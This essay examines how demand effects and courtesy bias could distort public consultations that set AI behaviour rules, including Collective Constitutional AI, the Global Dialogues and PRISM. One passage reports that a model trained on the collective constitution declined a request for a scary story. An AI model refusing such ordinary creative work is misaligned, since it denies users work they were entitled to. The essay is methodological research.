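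To test whether demand effects could be producing political scientists' findings, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents. One examined whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party. Some respondents read only the instructions, and others also read the hypothesis. In one version, some read that the researchers expected people to choose friendly outlets, and others read that they expected people to choose critical ones. Respondents who had read a hypothesis were more likely to identify it later, but the experiments' results stayed about the same.

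The researchers then offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this sometimes moved answers in that direction. For example, describing a hypothetical country as a democracy normally makes people less willing to attack it, and the bonus enlarged that effect by 14 percentage points. The bonus had no such influence on respondents from Qualtrics, a survey company.

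Clever respondents may guess the hypothesis without help, so ordinary results may already contain a demand effect. To test this, Mummolo and Peterson checked whether people who had guessed correctly in one experiment responded differently from others in the next. The effect was six points larger among those who had guessed correctly, but this difference could be due to chance. Even if the difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate a typical effect only from about 18 points to 21.

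Online experiments have found small demand effects partly because many respondents weren't paying attention. Many couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it, particularly in the Qualtrics samples. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative panel, about 65% failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to the researchers' messages. Inattention limits demand effects online, but it would be odd to count on it in a village meeting.

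Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested how much a dishonest researcher could distort results. In four standard comparisons from behavioural economics, they used strong messages to push participants in the two conditions in whichever directions would spoil the result. In one comparison, people decided how much of $20 to give to a food bank, and in one condition the researchers doubled the gift. Among students who read no message, doubling raised the amount the food bank received by $7.65. When messages pushed students to give less in the doubled condition and more in the ordinary one, the difference was still $6.20.

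Across 236 students, 756 people on Mechanical Turk and 732 on Prolific, another recruitment website, the messages never erased or reversed a real difference. In both online samples, they did create a false difference in a comparison where the true one is close to zero. Those samples were large enough for even a small shift to register as a finding. The messages moved answers by only about 0.1 standard deviations in each direction, much less than the same kind of request did in 2016 and 2017. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the study design, better quality checks or changes in the pool of online workers may explain the drop.

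The study closest in subject to a consultation about values is *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), in which 2,254 people on Prolific played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they thought the researchers were looking for, but there was no sign that it changed their behaviour, moral judgements or attitudes.

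de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review this literature and judge the threat limited. In their view, good design is normally enough to deal with it, and bounds work well where doubts remain. The review carries the same abstract as a chapter they submitted in December 2024, and all three reviewers had worked on one of the experiments above. It is a well-informed summary of the evidence, but not independent confirmation of it.

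Research on sensitive questions gives a similar impression. In *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) collected thirty years of list experiments, which let people answer without revealing their individual reply. They define sensitivity bias as misreporting caused by fear of judgment or punishment from others, which includes social desirability bias. The bias they found was often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. However, a small average can hide larger shifts in opposite directions. If half a village overstates its support for a rule by 10 points and the other half understates it by 10, the average bias is zero, but the village will look more or less divided than it is.

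### When the level is the result

Most of these experiments test whether a difference between two groups persists despite demand effects. In a 2018 chapter, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson wrote that they knew of no study in which demand effects had been shown to change the qualitative conclusion. That conclusion is usually about which group scores higher, whereas a consultation is more likely to report a level, such as the share of people who approve a rule.

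Suppose a project asks villagers about the visitor's rule on correcting elders. A randomly chosen half hear only the rule, and the others also hear a reason for it. Privately, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second approve of the rule. The table shows two ways courtesy could change the reported approval rates.

| | Bare rule | Rule with a reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private approval | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
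| Courtesy adds 15 points to each group | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Courtesy turns a quarter of private noes into yeses | 55% | 62.5% | 7.5 points |

A researcher who wants to know whether giving a reason helps will reach the right conclusion in both cases. But a project that adopts every rule with majority support will adopt the bare rule, even though 60% of the villagers who heard it reject it privately. Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake, because it makes the two groups alike in courtesy as well as opinion.

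The conclusion about the difference between groups can be correct even when the approval levels are almost meaningless. If courtesy turns a fraction c of private noes into yeses in both groups, the difference shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size but keeps its direction. Suppose nine in ten objectors say yes out of politeness. Reported approval is then 94% for the bare rule and 95% with the reason. A large enough experiment would still correctly find that the reason helps, even though both figures are more than 40 points too high.

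Mummolo and Peterson measured how much the difference between groups changed when respondents knew the hypothesis. Their estimates would not show a shift that raised both groups' answers equally, which limits what a consultation can take from their study. Winichakul and colleagues also measured how far the answers themselves moved, but their main conclusion is still about differences between groups.

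The 2018 bounds are more useful here because they apply to levels. When people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. If approval of a rule responded like the average of the 11 tasks, the weak bounds would be 6.5 points apart and the strong ones 30. In the worst case, where people are already as obliging as the upward message could make them, a reported 55% would mean private approval of 48.5% by the weak bounds and 25% by the strong ones. This is only a conversion of units, since nobody in those experiments voted on a rule. Still, an effect that economists reasonably call modest could change the result of a close vote.

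A difference between two groups is reliable only when both receive the same hints about what the researcher wants. de Quidt and colleagues give the example of a man with $10 who would privately give away $4 whether or not the recipient knew about the choice. In one version of the game he senses that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5, and in the other he senses that she wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment finds a $5 difference even though he would privately give the same amount in both versions. The same thing could happen in the village if the version with a reason sounded like the visitor's own plea for the rule. A consultation that ranks several proposals is therefore better protected from demand effects than one that reports approval for each, provided that participants cannot tell which proposal the organisers prefer.

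### Why the field results may be larger

The model also offers a way to compare the settings. Roughly,

shift in the answer ≈ wish to please × belief about what the asker wants ÷ cost of departing from one's private answer

The belief runs from −1 to +1 as before, and the cost is how quickly saying something else becomes expensive or uncomfortable. A village consultation could differ from an online experiment in all three terms. Most of what follows is inference, because few studies have varied these features directly.

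Meeting the asker in person should strengthen both people's wish to please her and their beliefs about what would please her. In the 2017 version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues acknowledged that anonymity may make demand effects harder to induce online, so their bounds could be too narrow. They left the comparison with in-person laboratories to others. Mummolo and Peterson note that older theories considered demand effects least likely in automated experiments, because the main cues in laboratories came from contact with the experimenter. Winichakul and colleagues' student sample doesn't provide an in-person comparison either, because the students took part online and listened to recorded instructions, although the paper calls them a laboratory sample.

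Status and future benefits probably matter as well. A World Bank blog post about the 2018 paper points out that its participants were dealing with trivial sums, never met the researchers and had no reason to think their answers would affect later benefits. People in an aid programme may have received life-changing amounts of money and several visits from officials. The post's own examples are mixed. Firms that had taken part in a business-plan programme overstated their employment to the government, which fits this explanation. In a cash-transfer programme tied to schooling, people overstated school attendance, but those outside the programme did so more than those in it. Gratitude can't explain that difference, but hope of joining later might.

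Evidence is mixed on whether demand effects shrink when money is at stake. When participants pressed keys for no bonus, strong demand messages changed their effort about 3.5 times as much as when they earned a cent per 100 points. Weak messages did not show this difference. In other tasks, people responded just as much when deciding about real money as when deciding about imaginary money, perhaps because they could lose only about a dollar at most. If stakes do matter, consultations are vulnerable to demand effects, because respondents give up nothing by approving a rule.

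Firm opinions should also be harder to shift. Many Americans have preferred one party's news to another's for years, whereas the Bangalore drivers were judging a 21-second clip. A villager's view of how an assistant should treat elders could be firm or easily shifted, since she may have firm views about respect but none about software. None of these experiments varied how firm the opinion was, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

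The studies also differ in how rude a frank answer would seem. The online messages mostly told people what researchers expected, and few people feel rude when they fail to confirm a prediction. The Bangalore interviewer said that the player was hers. People responded much more strongly to "do us a favor", which suggests that a personal request influences answers more than a forecast does, though nobody has compared a forecast with a claim of ownership in the same experiment.

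Face-to-face contact with a high-status stranger is unlikely to fully explain the Bangalore result, because such contact doesn't always have a large effect. In Sierra Leone, players gave 19% more when a white foreigner was present. Online, people who read the weak "less" message gave 17% less than those who read the weak "more" message, and the strong messages produced a gap of 42%. The foreigner's presence therefore changed gifts about as much as the weak messages did. The comparison is loose, since the foreigner may have affected people in other ways, but it suggests that what people were judging, and whose it was, may explain more of the Bangalore result than face-to-face contact does.

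The weak bounds are a reasonable first guess at the error for an anonymous web form, where there is no product to admire, but they are probably too narrow for a developer's demonstration. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning people to the web form or the demonstration, asking both groups the same questions about AI, and repeating a few of them at the end with a strong message in one direction or the other. De Quidt and colleagues found that repeating a task this way gave similar ranges to using separate groups, so the test would need few extra participants.

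## Where can the wish to please enter collective constitutions and assemblies?

The best-documented attempt to write an AI model's rules by public vote used an anonymous web form, a setting where demand effects are usually small. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that organises public input on AI. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, turned the most widely accepted proposals into a collective constitution, and trained a model to follow it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in enough detail to identify where a wish to please could have changed the outcome. But every participant read the same introduction from the same sponsor, so nobody can tell from the data whether it did. The distortions described below are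 possible, but nobody has measured them.

### Recruitment and the introduction

A survey company recruited a sample that resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. Each screening question listed AI among other topics, such as TikTok or food, so it was hard to guess which answer would qualify.

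Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But the filter required people to have both read about AI and talked about it recently, which is much stricter. It probably favoured people who find AI interesting, and they may resemble Orne's volunteers, who wanted the experiment to succeed.

The introduction began "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Participants read that a team of AI researchers wanted the chatbot to follow the public's values, and that voting would give them a part in decisions at "a leading AI lab". Claude appeared only as one of three examples of a chatbot. The introduction didn't reveal which rules the lab preferred, so participants who wanted to please the lab had little indication of how to vote. But it presented the lab as well-meaning and in need of constructive suggestions.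 Someone who thought the lab shouldn't build the chatbot at all would have had to express that as a rule for the chatbot.

The format also removed several reasons to be polite. People voted alone, the researchers identified them only by a random number, and nobody had just shown them a product.

### Example statements and public statements

The project used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 example statements because people in pilots without examples had been confused and had made unusable suggestions. Such examples also show participants what sort of rule the researchers consider proper. The researchers tried to limit this by including a range of views, some of which conflicted. They thought the examples were unlikely to have made much difference, since participants eventually voted on 275 statements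 and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the researchers' own.

The finished constitution suggests that the examples mattered somewhat more than that. At least nine of the 21 survive, almost word for word or merged with similar statements, in nine of its 75 principles. Five of those nine examples came from the seven that the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants may have followed the researchers' lead, but the nine include rules against threats and torture, which most people would accept whoever proposed them. Voters also did not accept everything the researchers wrote, since none of the eight examples that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial survived in recognisable form.

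Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant everyone who wrote a rule had just read about 30 others. The first contributors read mostly the researchers' examples, and later ones read statements by people who had read those examples, so the tone of the examples could carry over even after they had become a small minority of the statements.

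People submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators reduced them to 275. They used criteria set beforehand and preferred rewriting a statement to deleting it. They removed hateful, duplicate and unintelligible statements, along with some that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Some blunt suggestions survived moderation and reached the vote, including "AI should not give advice".

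### Agree, disagree or pass

Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, by choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". This format is vulnerable to acquiescence, and the statements probably made it worse because many describe behaviour that sounds plainly good, such as being kind or telling the truth. A tired person on the 35th statement can click "Agree" without considering what it would mean for a chatbot to be kind. Reluctant people could instead choose "Pass", which counted as not agreeing.

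The researchers didn't pair each statement with its opposite, as survey researchers do to estimate and correct for acquiescence. Two of their examples were nearly opposites. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution. Since the project published its anonymised votes, anyone could count how many people agreed with both.

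Huang and colleagues instead found the high level of agreement encouraging. They calculated a polarisation index for each statement, equal to 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The index is 1 when the two shares are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, and they suggested that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

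Acquiescence also lowers this index whenever most people already agree with a statement. If 70% privately accept the statement and 30% reject it, the index should be 0.6. But if a fifth of people agree with anything, the reported split is 76% to 24% and the index falls to 0.48, so the statement looks less divisive than it is.

### How the agreement score works

A simple majority vote would let a large group impose its rules on a smaller one. To avoid this, the project's software first sorted people by how they had voted. It summarised each person's votes as a position on a two-dimensional map and then grouped people who were close together. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score, which Polis calls group-aware consensus:

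score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The formula multiplies the shares of all groups when there are more than two. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one accept a rule, about two-thirds of all participants accept it, but its score is only 0.18 because a high score requires support in both groups.

The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group.

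Suppose half of each group privately accepts a rule, so that its true score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose also that a fifth of each group agrees with any statement, whatever they think of it. Half of those people would not otherwise have agreed, so agreement rises from 50% to 60% in both groups and the score rises to 0.36. That is nearly one and a half times the true score but still far below 0.723, so the rule would have failed either way. Politeness matters more for the rules in the lower rows of this hypothetical table.

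| What changes the votes | Private agreement, groups A and B | True score | Reported agreement | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of people agree with anything | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 60%, 60% | 0.36 |
| A fifth of people agree with anything | 82%, 82% | 0.67 | 86%, 86% | 0.73 |
| A third of objectors accept a rule because it sounds decent | 80%, 80% | 0.64 | 87%, 87% | 0.75 |
| A third of objectors in the smaller group agree out of politeness | 92%, 70% | 0.64 | 92%, 80% | 0.74 |

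The second row, which passes only because of acquiescence, overstates the danger in this project because the researchers picked the highest-ranked statements instead of fixing a cutoff beforehand. If a fifth of people agreed with everything, nearly all the scores would rise and the ranking would stay much the same. The constitution would contain almost the same rules, but their support would look stronger than it was.

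The last two rows are more serious because the error affects some rules more than others. A rule that sounds decent can rank above a blunter one with equal private support. The score protects a minority only if its members are willing to vote against the majority. When enough of them vote yes out of politeness, they give up their veto without anyone noticing. If they do this on many statements, the software may not recognise them as a separate group, since it forms the groups from the same votes.

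Small shifts in reported agreement could have changed which rules got in. The median score was 0.70, just below the lowest successful score, so many statements must have been close to the cutoff. In the online experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, weak hints in opposite directions produced answers 0.13 standard deviations apart, which is about five percentage points when agreement is 85%. If 85% of each group reported agreement but private agreement were five points lower in both, a score of 0.72 would drop to 0.64. This estimate is rough because the experiments used other kinds of task.

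### From a polite yes to an instruction

Participants were not involved in the final step, so courtesy could no longer change their answers, but rewriting their statements could make an existing error worse. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses instructions for choosing between two possible replies, so the researchers changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who had mildly agreed that a chatbot should be respectful was now recorded as wanting as much respect as possible. To limit their own influence, three people independently merged similar statements, settled their differences by consensus, and changed as few words as they could.

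One of the resulting principles favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the finished model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution told one. The participants who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may not have been thinking of fiction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown people examples of model behaviour to connect abstract principles with their consequences. Without such examples, a perfectly frank person could have voted the same way, but it is also easier to agree with a rule out of courtesy.

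The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later gave the same tools to smaller communities, and its *Community Models* describes three of them. Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences each wrote a constitution and received a chatbot that followed it. They were enthusiastic about writing the rules but made little use of the chatbots. This could be a sign of courtesy bias, with the enthusiasm partly for CIP's benefit. CIP's simpler explanation is that people could already get what they wanted by giving instructions to an ordinary chatbot. The usage figures are consistent with both explanations.

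CIP also noticed that people agreed easily on ideas such as "be fair" but found it much harder to say what an AI should do differently. The former prisoners, however, produced a specific rule that the chatbot should always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. A wish to please is unlikely to explain such a specific rule, and they had a practical reason to care about it. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear.

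### The Global Dialogues

CIP's largest exercise is the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with about 1,000 people each. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how a round works. Prolific, a recruitment website, finds participants in more than 70 countries, and they spend about 30 minutes on a platform called Remesh. They answer questions in one of seven languages, write their own opinions, and vote on other people's. The software translates the opinions and ranks them by consensus.

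Two striking figures published by the Collective Intelligence Project for 2025 appear to be wrong. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of the year, reports that over 10,000 people took part and that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of the same year's data, reports more than 6,000 participants over seven rounds and 37% agreement. The four rounds listed in the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* had between 986 and 1,065 participants each, which fits the lower total. The 58% probably belongs to a different question. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% of people in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives.

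Even 37% may be too high, because the question asked people whether they agreed with a claim. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that in a later round (the ninth, with 1,103 participants), 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when participants had to choose how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% picked an AI deciding for them. About half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues.

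That gap can't all be attributed to acquiescence, because the two questions are about different things. A person can believe that a machine would decide better and still not want it to. But a developer who read only the first result could easily conclude that a third of the world is ready to let machines make its decisions.

Some questions had an answer that was both attractive and respectable. In the same round, 77.2% of people said they would be more likely to join in if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household. The offer sounds useful, saying yes requires nothing of them, and good citizens are supposed to take part. People overstate how often they vote, so saying they would take part is weak evidence of what they would do.

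On Remesh, a habit of agreeing could also affect predicted votes as well as the ones people cast. Participants vote on only a few of the opinions others have written. A statistical model predicts their votes on the rest, and the published "percent agree" score is an estimate that relies on those predictions. If people are too generous towards the opinions they see, the model will predict similar generosity towards the ones they don't. As with the Polis score, how much this matters would depend on whether people are equally generous towards all opinions.

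Several AI developers have a visible interest in the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites laboratories, companies and governments to submit questions and to promise to take the answers into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute made that promise for alignment assemblies in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI also hosted an event for a competition that used the data. Participants who knew this might want to be kind to the developers, or might see a chance to complain to them.

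The answers show little sign of a wish to please. Across the 2025 rounds, 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. In the ninth round, 70.6% said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than people. Experiments by Winichakul and colleagues also give some reassurance about the recruitment method, since even strong messages changed Prolific participants' answers only slightly. Question wording is probably a larger risk here than politeness towards a sponsor.

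The background information that organisers provide is harder to judge. CIP wants participants to consider trade-offs before they answer, so somebody has to choose which trade-offs to mention. For the ninth round, specialists in AI and democracy helped to inform the questions and the overall narrative. This may well have made the questions clearer, but it also gave people who work on AI for democracy a say in how the public heard about it, and participants could have picked up on those specialists' hopes.

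### Ranking replies for OpenAI

OpenAI chose a format that makes acquiescence almost impossible, because participants had to rank replies and could not put them all first. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries helped to test the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each from best to worst, and explained the ranking. They did not vote on the document itself. In OpenAI's earlier pilot studies, around 1,000 people also reviewed proposed rules, which gives more scope for simple approval.

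Ranking still leaves some cues. OpenAI selected the requests and generated the four replies, three to represent different opinions and one with its GPT-4o model. Participants who wanted a different kind of reply could say so only in a written comment. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good reply before or alongside writing their own, and those criteria could have suggested what OpenAI considered important. If participants knew who was asking, they might have favoured replies that sounded responsible, though they couldn't tell which of the four best fit OpenAI's rules.

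OpenAI compared participants' rankings with the Model Spec by asking another AI model to rank the same replies according to the document. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This is better evidence of support than 80% approval of the Model Spec would have been, because participants were not judging the company's own rules. But OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. If people who rate AI replies tend to reward respectable-sounding answers, the model may have learned to do the same, which would explain some of the agreement.

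OpenAI then drafted changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements and, after internal review, adopted some and rejected others. It didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. Asking would have caught some misunderstandings, but it would also have introduced courtesy bias in its plainest form, because participants would have been telling a company whether it had listened to them properly.

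### Governments as sponsors

In 2024, AI-generated advertisements were defrauding people across Taiwan. One showed the head of the chip company Nvidia giving investment advice in Mandarin. Citizens already knew the problem well when Taiwan held an alignment assembly about it. The digital ministry invited people by text message, and several hundred discussed possible remedies in small online groups. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) presents this public response as a model for aligning AI.

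Here the government was plainly the sponsor and wanted to act. Fear is an unlikely source of error, since Tannenberg found little or no difference in democracies between people who suspected a government sponsor and those who didn't. A desire to help is more plausible. When a ministry asks what to do about fraud, participants know that "nothing" is an unhelpful answer. But most people want to stop fraud whoever is asking, so strong support for action needs less explanation than strong support for something like government use of facial recognition.

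Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Independence would remove one obvious party to please, but only if participants believed in it. Over half of the Afrobarometer's respondents thought the government had sent the interviewer, despite being told otherwise. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include public deliberation in international AI governance, was designing community assemblies in September 2026. In local assemblies, people who disagreed would have to do so in front of people they know, which web forms mostly avoid.

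### Discussion in front of others

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes live discussions that Google DeepMind held by video, among strangers, between December 2022 and March 2023. In these discussions, 44 Americans from four historically marginalised groups talked about how a chatbot should behave. Women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians had two sessions each. Each session lasted 90 minutes and had four to six participants, who received $150 in total whatever they said.

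Before meeting, participants privately rated six to nine chatbot replies on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and gave their reasons. A professional moderator then led a discussion of each reply, making sure people took turns and responded to one another. A researcher attended but stayed off the participants' screens. Participants went by two letters instead of their names. After discussing each reply, they rated it again, and the others in the group couldn't see these ratings.

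Several of these choices make it easier to disagree. People who write down a private opinion before the meeting have a position to defend in it, and people whose second rating is hidden don't have to pretend to be convinced. Comparing the two ratings can show how far discussion moved people, but not why. They may have heard a good argument or taken the majority's view as a sign that their own was mistaken.

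The demand effect in STELA probably pushed participants towards criticism. Bergman and colleagues chose replies they expected to be borderline and asked members of marginalised groups whether they were appropriate. A participant could easily infer that the researchers hoped to hear about offence. The researchers then wrote rules from participants' objections and suggestions for better replies. They kept a rule even when only one of the two researchers analysing a session had found it in the discussion. Outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said.

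STELA's procedure was almost the opposite of the one that produced Anthropic's collective constitution. It didn't require consensus, and a single person's complaint could become a rule. Polite agreement therefore couldn't make a rule look popular, but a rule could be missing because participants kept quiet, and a complaint made to be helpful could become a rule without anyone else's support. Still, the participants' comments read as more than fault-finding. One said that an answer about unequal internet access was partly correct but ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Several wanted a polite chatbot, but not at the expense of the truth.

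### What village meetings leave out

Bergman and colleagues cite a 1994 article by Robert Chambers on participatory rural appraisal. In this method, villagers draw maps of their land, rank their problems and discuss what a development project should do, often outdoors and in front of the project's staff. The anthropologist David Mosse worked on a British-funded farming project in western India that used the method in the early 1990s, and became one of the method's best-known critics.

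Mosse argued that these sessions were public events, and that this affected how people behaved. Influential villagers could present their own interests as those of the whole village, and once they had done so in front of outsiders, it was difficult for anyone junior to object. The staff then recorded an official consensus. Women often couldn't come at the times and places chosen for the meetings, and they couldn't comfortably raise some of their concerns in public. Mosse later described a further problem. Villagers learned what the project could provide and asked for that, so the project could report that its plans met local needs.

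The hope of aid can shape a whole village's answers without anyone trying to flatter the people asking. A village that expects an AI project to provide a farming assistant has good reason to say it needs one, even if it would rather have a better road.

In 2001, Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari published a collection of such criticisms under the title *Participation: The New Tyranny?* In his own chapter, Cooke used social psychology to argue that discussion can lead groups to decisions their members wouldn't have made alone. One of his examples is the Abilene paradox, in which a group agrees to something nobody in it wants because each person thinks the others want it. This can easily happen among polite people. If every villager assumes her neighbours like the visitor's AI assistant, they may all praise it, and each one's praise will reinforce the others' mistaken belief.

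Defenders of participation accept much of this as a description of bad meetings. Chambers had long insisted that outsiders should listen more, hand over control and watch for people who were missing or silent. Meeting women or poorer villagers separately was already good practice. Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan replied to the critics in 2004 with *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?*, a collection which argued that participation could shift power when it was part of a wider political effort.

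A more direct reply is that discussion can break a false consensus as well as create one. The Abilene paradox lasts only until somebody says she doesn't want to go. A woman who dislikes the assistant may assume she is the only one and keep quiet out of courtesy in a private interview, but in a well-run meeting she may hear a neighbour complain first. Bergman and colleagues expect discussion to also help people understand their own preferences, which matters when they haven't thought about the topic before. Whether a meeting has this effect probably depends on who speaks first and how risky it is to contradict them.

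The farmer told the visitor in an interview at home that she approved of his proposed rule about correcting elders. She privately disliked it but wanted to please him. At a village meeting with the elders in the front row, she could say what she thinks and be praised for it, while her cousin, who thinks half of the elders' advice is useless, would have to keep quiet. The interviews might show broad support for the rule and the meeting unanimous opposition, and the visitor couldn't tell from either result how divided the village is.

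## What do cross-cultural preference datasets record besides values?

Courtesy is less obvious in preference datasets than in village visits, because people judge text on a screen instead of answering a guest who hopes for praise. People can prefer a reply for many reasons, and the dataset may record only which reply they preferred, yet developers often treat these judgements as evidence of what people value.

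*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records far more than preferences. Its participants were 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, who were paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Each participant first described their own values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI. They then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community.

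In each conversation, the participant typed an opening message and received replies from up to four of the study's 21 models. She rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show her the number, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The model she rated highest continued the conversation. Afterwards she rated possible reasons for choosing that model and wrote a few sentences about the conversation as a whole.

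Suppose the farmer joins a project like this and asks whether to follow an elder's advice about spraying. One reply says the elder is wrong, and another suggests talking it over with him. If she prefers the second because she thinks a machine should respect elders, she is expressing a value. If she prefers it because it names the pest correctly, she is judging quality. She might also choose it because she guesses that the people paying her want a well-mannered assistant. And if she gives both replies 90 because she gives everything 90, her scores mostly reflect how she uses the scale. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell which of these reasons explains them.

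Sometimes the reason for a preference is fairly clear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a PRISM participant who asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office years earlier, and the participant preferred GPT-4's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa. That choice reveals very little about the participant's values.

### What the 11.4% figure means

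Yao, Hwang and colleagues examined how often PRISM participants explained their preferences in terms of values in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026). They used only the conversations about values or controversies, where values should matter most, and had a language model sort the reasons in participants' written feedback. Participants explicitly attributed their preference to the reply's fit with their values in only 11.4% of the feedback. They mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and many gave more than one reason.

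Yao and colleagues also estimated how much the preferred and rejected replies differed in the values they expressed. If values usually decided the choice, people should mention them more often as that difference grows. The share mentioning values rose from 5.7% in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% as the difference grew. Yao and colleagues conclude that preferences alone are not a reliable sign of value alignment.

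The conclusion is reasonable, but values may have determined more than 11.4% of the choices. In their feedback question, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what an ideal interaction would look like and what was good, bad or missing, but not why they had preferred one reply to another. Someone could choose a reply because it respected her religion and then write only that it was too short. Values can also affect what people call helpful. A devout person, for example, may find advice on grief unhelpful if it never mentions prayer. The remaining 88.6% doesn't measure courtesy either, because people can sincerely prefer an answer for being correct.

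PRISM participants also rated statements beginning "I chose this response because". These ratings probably include some reasons that made little difference, whereas the written feedback probably leaves out some real ones. The ratings tended to bunch near the top of the scale, and when someone marks nearly every reason as very important, it is hard to tell which one decided their choice. Except on safety, the ratings closely followed how well participants thought the model had performed. They were only weakly related to what the same people had said mattered to them beforehand.

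Many participants may also have cared little whether an AI shared their values. In the survey before the conversations, participants rated the importance of value alignment at 54 out of 100 on average, with wide disagreement. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied the instructions participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. But participants meant different things by it, so two people who both asked for the truth could prefer opposite replies. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed.

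People can also fail to choose what they sincerely want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant picked the option with the most mistakes. A model trained on those choices would learn to repeat the mistakes, even though the participants may have been frank.

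Only one of the 1,500 participants, a farmer, asked for an AI that honours elders. The answers averaged 40 words and reflect whatever came to mind first, so this doesn't show that the others were indifferent to how an AI treats elders. The farmer might not have thought of it either until an assistant contradicted an elder.

### Choosing between similar replies

PRISM participants may have mentioned values so rarely because the replies they saw expressed similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four replies to everyday requests, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. People in every country disagreed widely. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular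 values and personal self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Someone who tells a chatbot about a loss and receives four secular replies can't show, by choosing one, that they wanted a religious reply.

Zhang and colleagues then tested what a model could learn from PRISM's replies. They replaced the human participants with a language model that always picked the reply closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and trained other models on its choices. With the original replies, most of the training methods barely moved the models towards that value. With more varied replies, the retrained models beat the untrained ones in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Courtesy can't explain the failure, because the language model chose replies only by how close they were to the value. Even frank people would have had trouble expressing those values by choosing among PRISM's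 replies.

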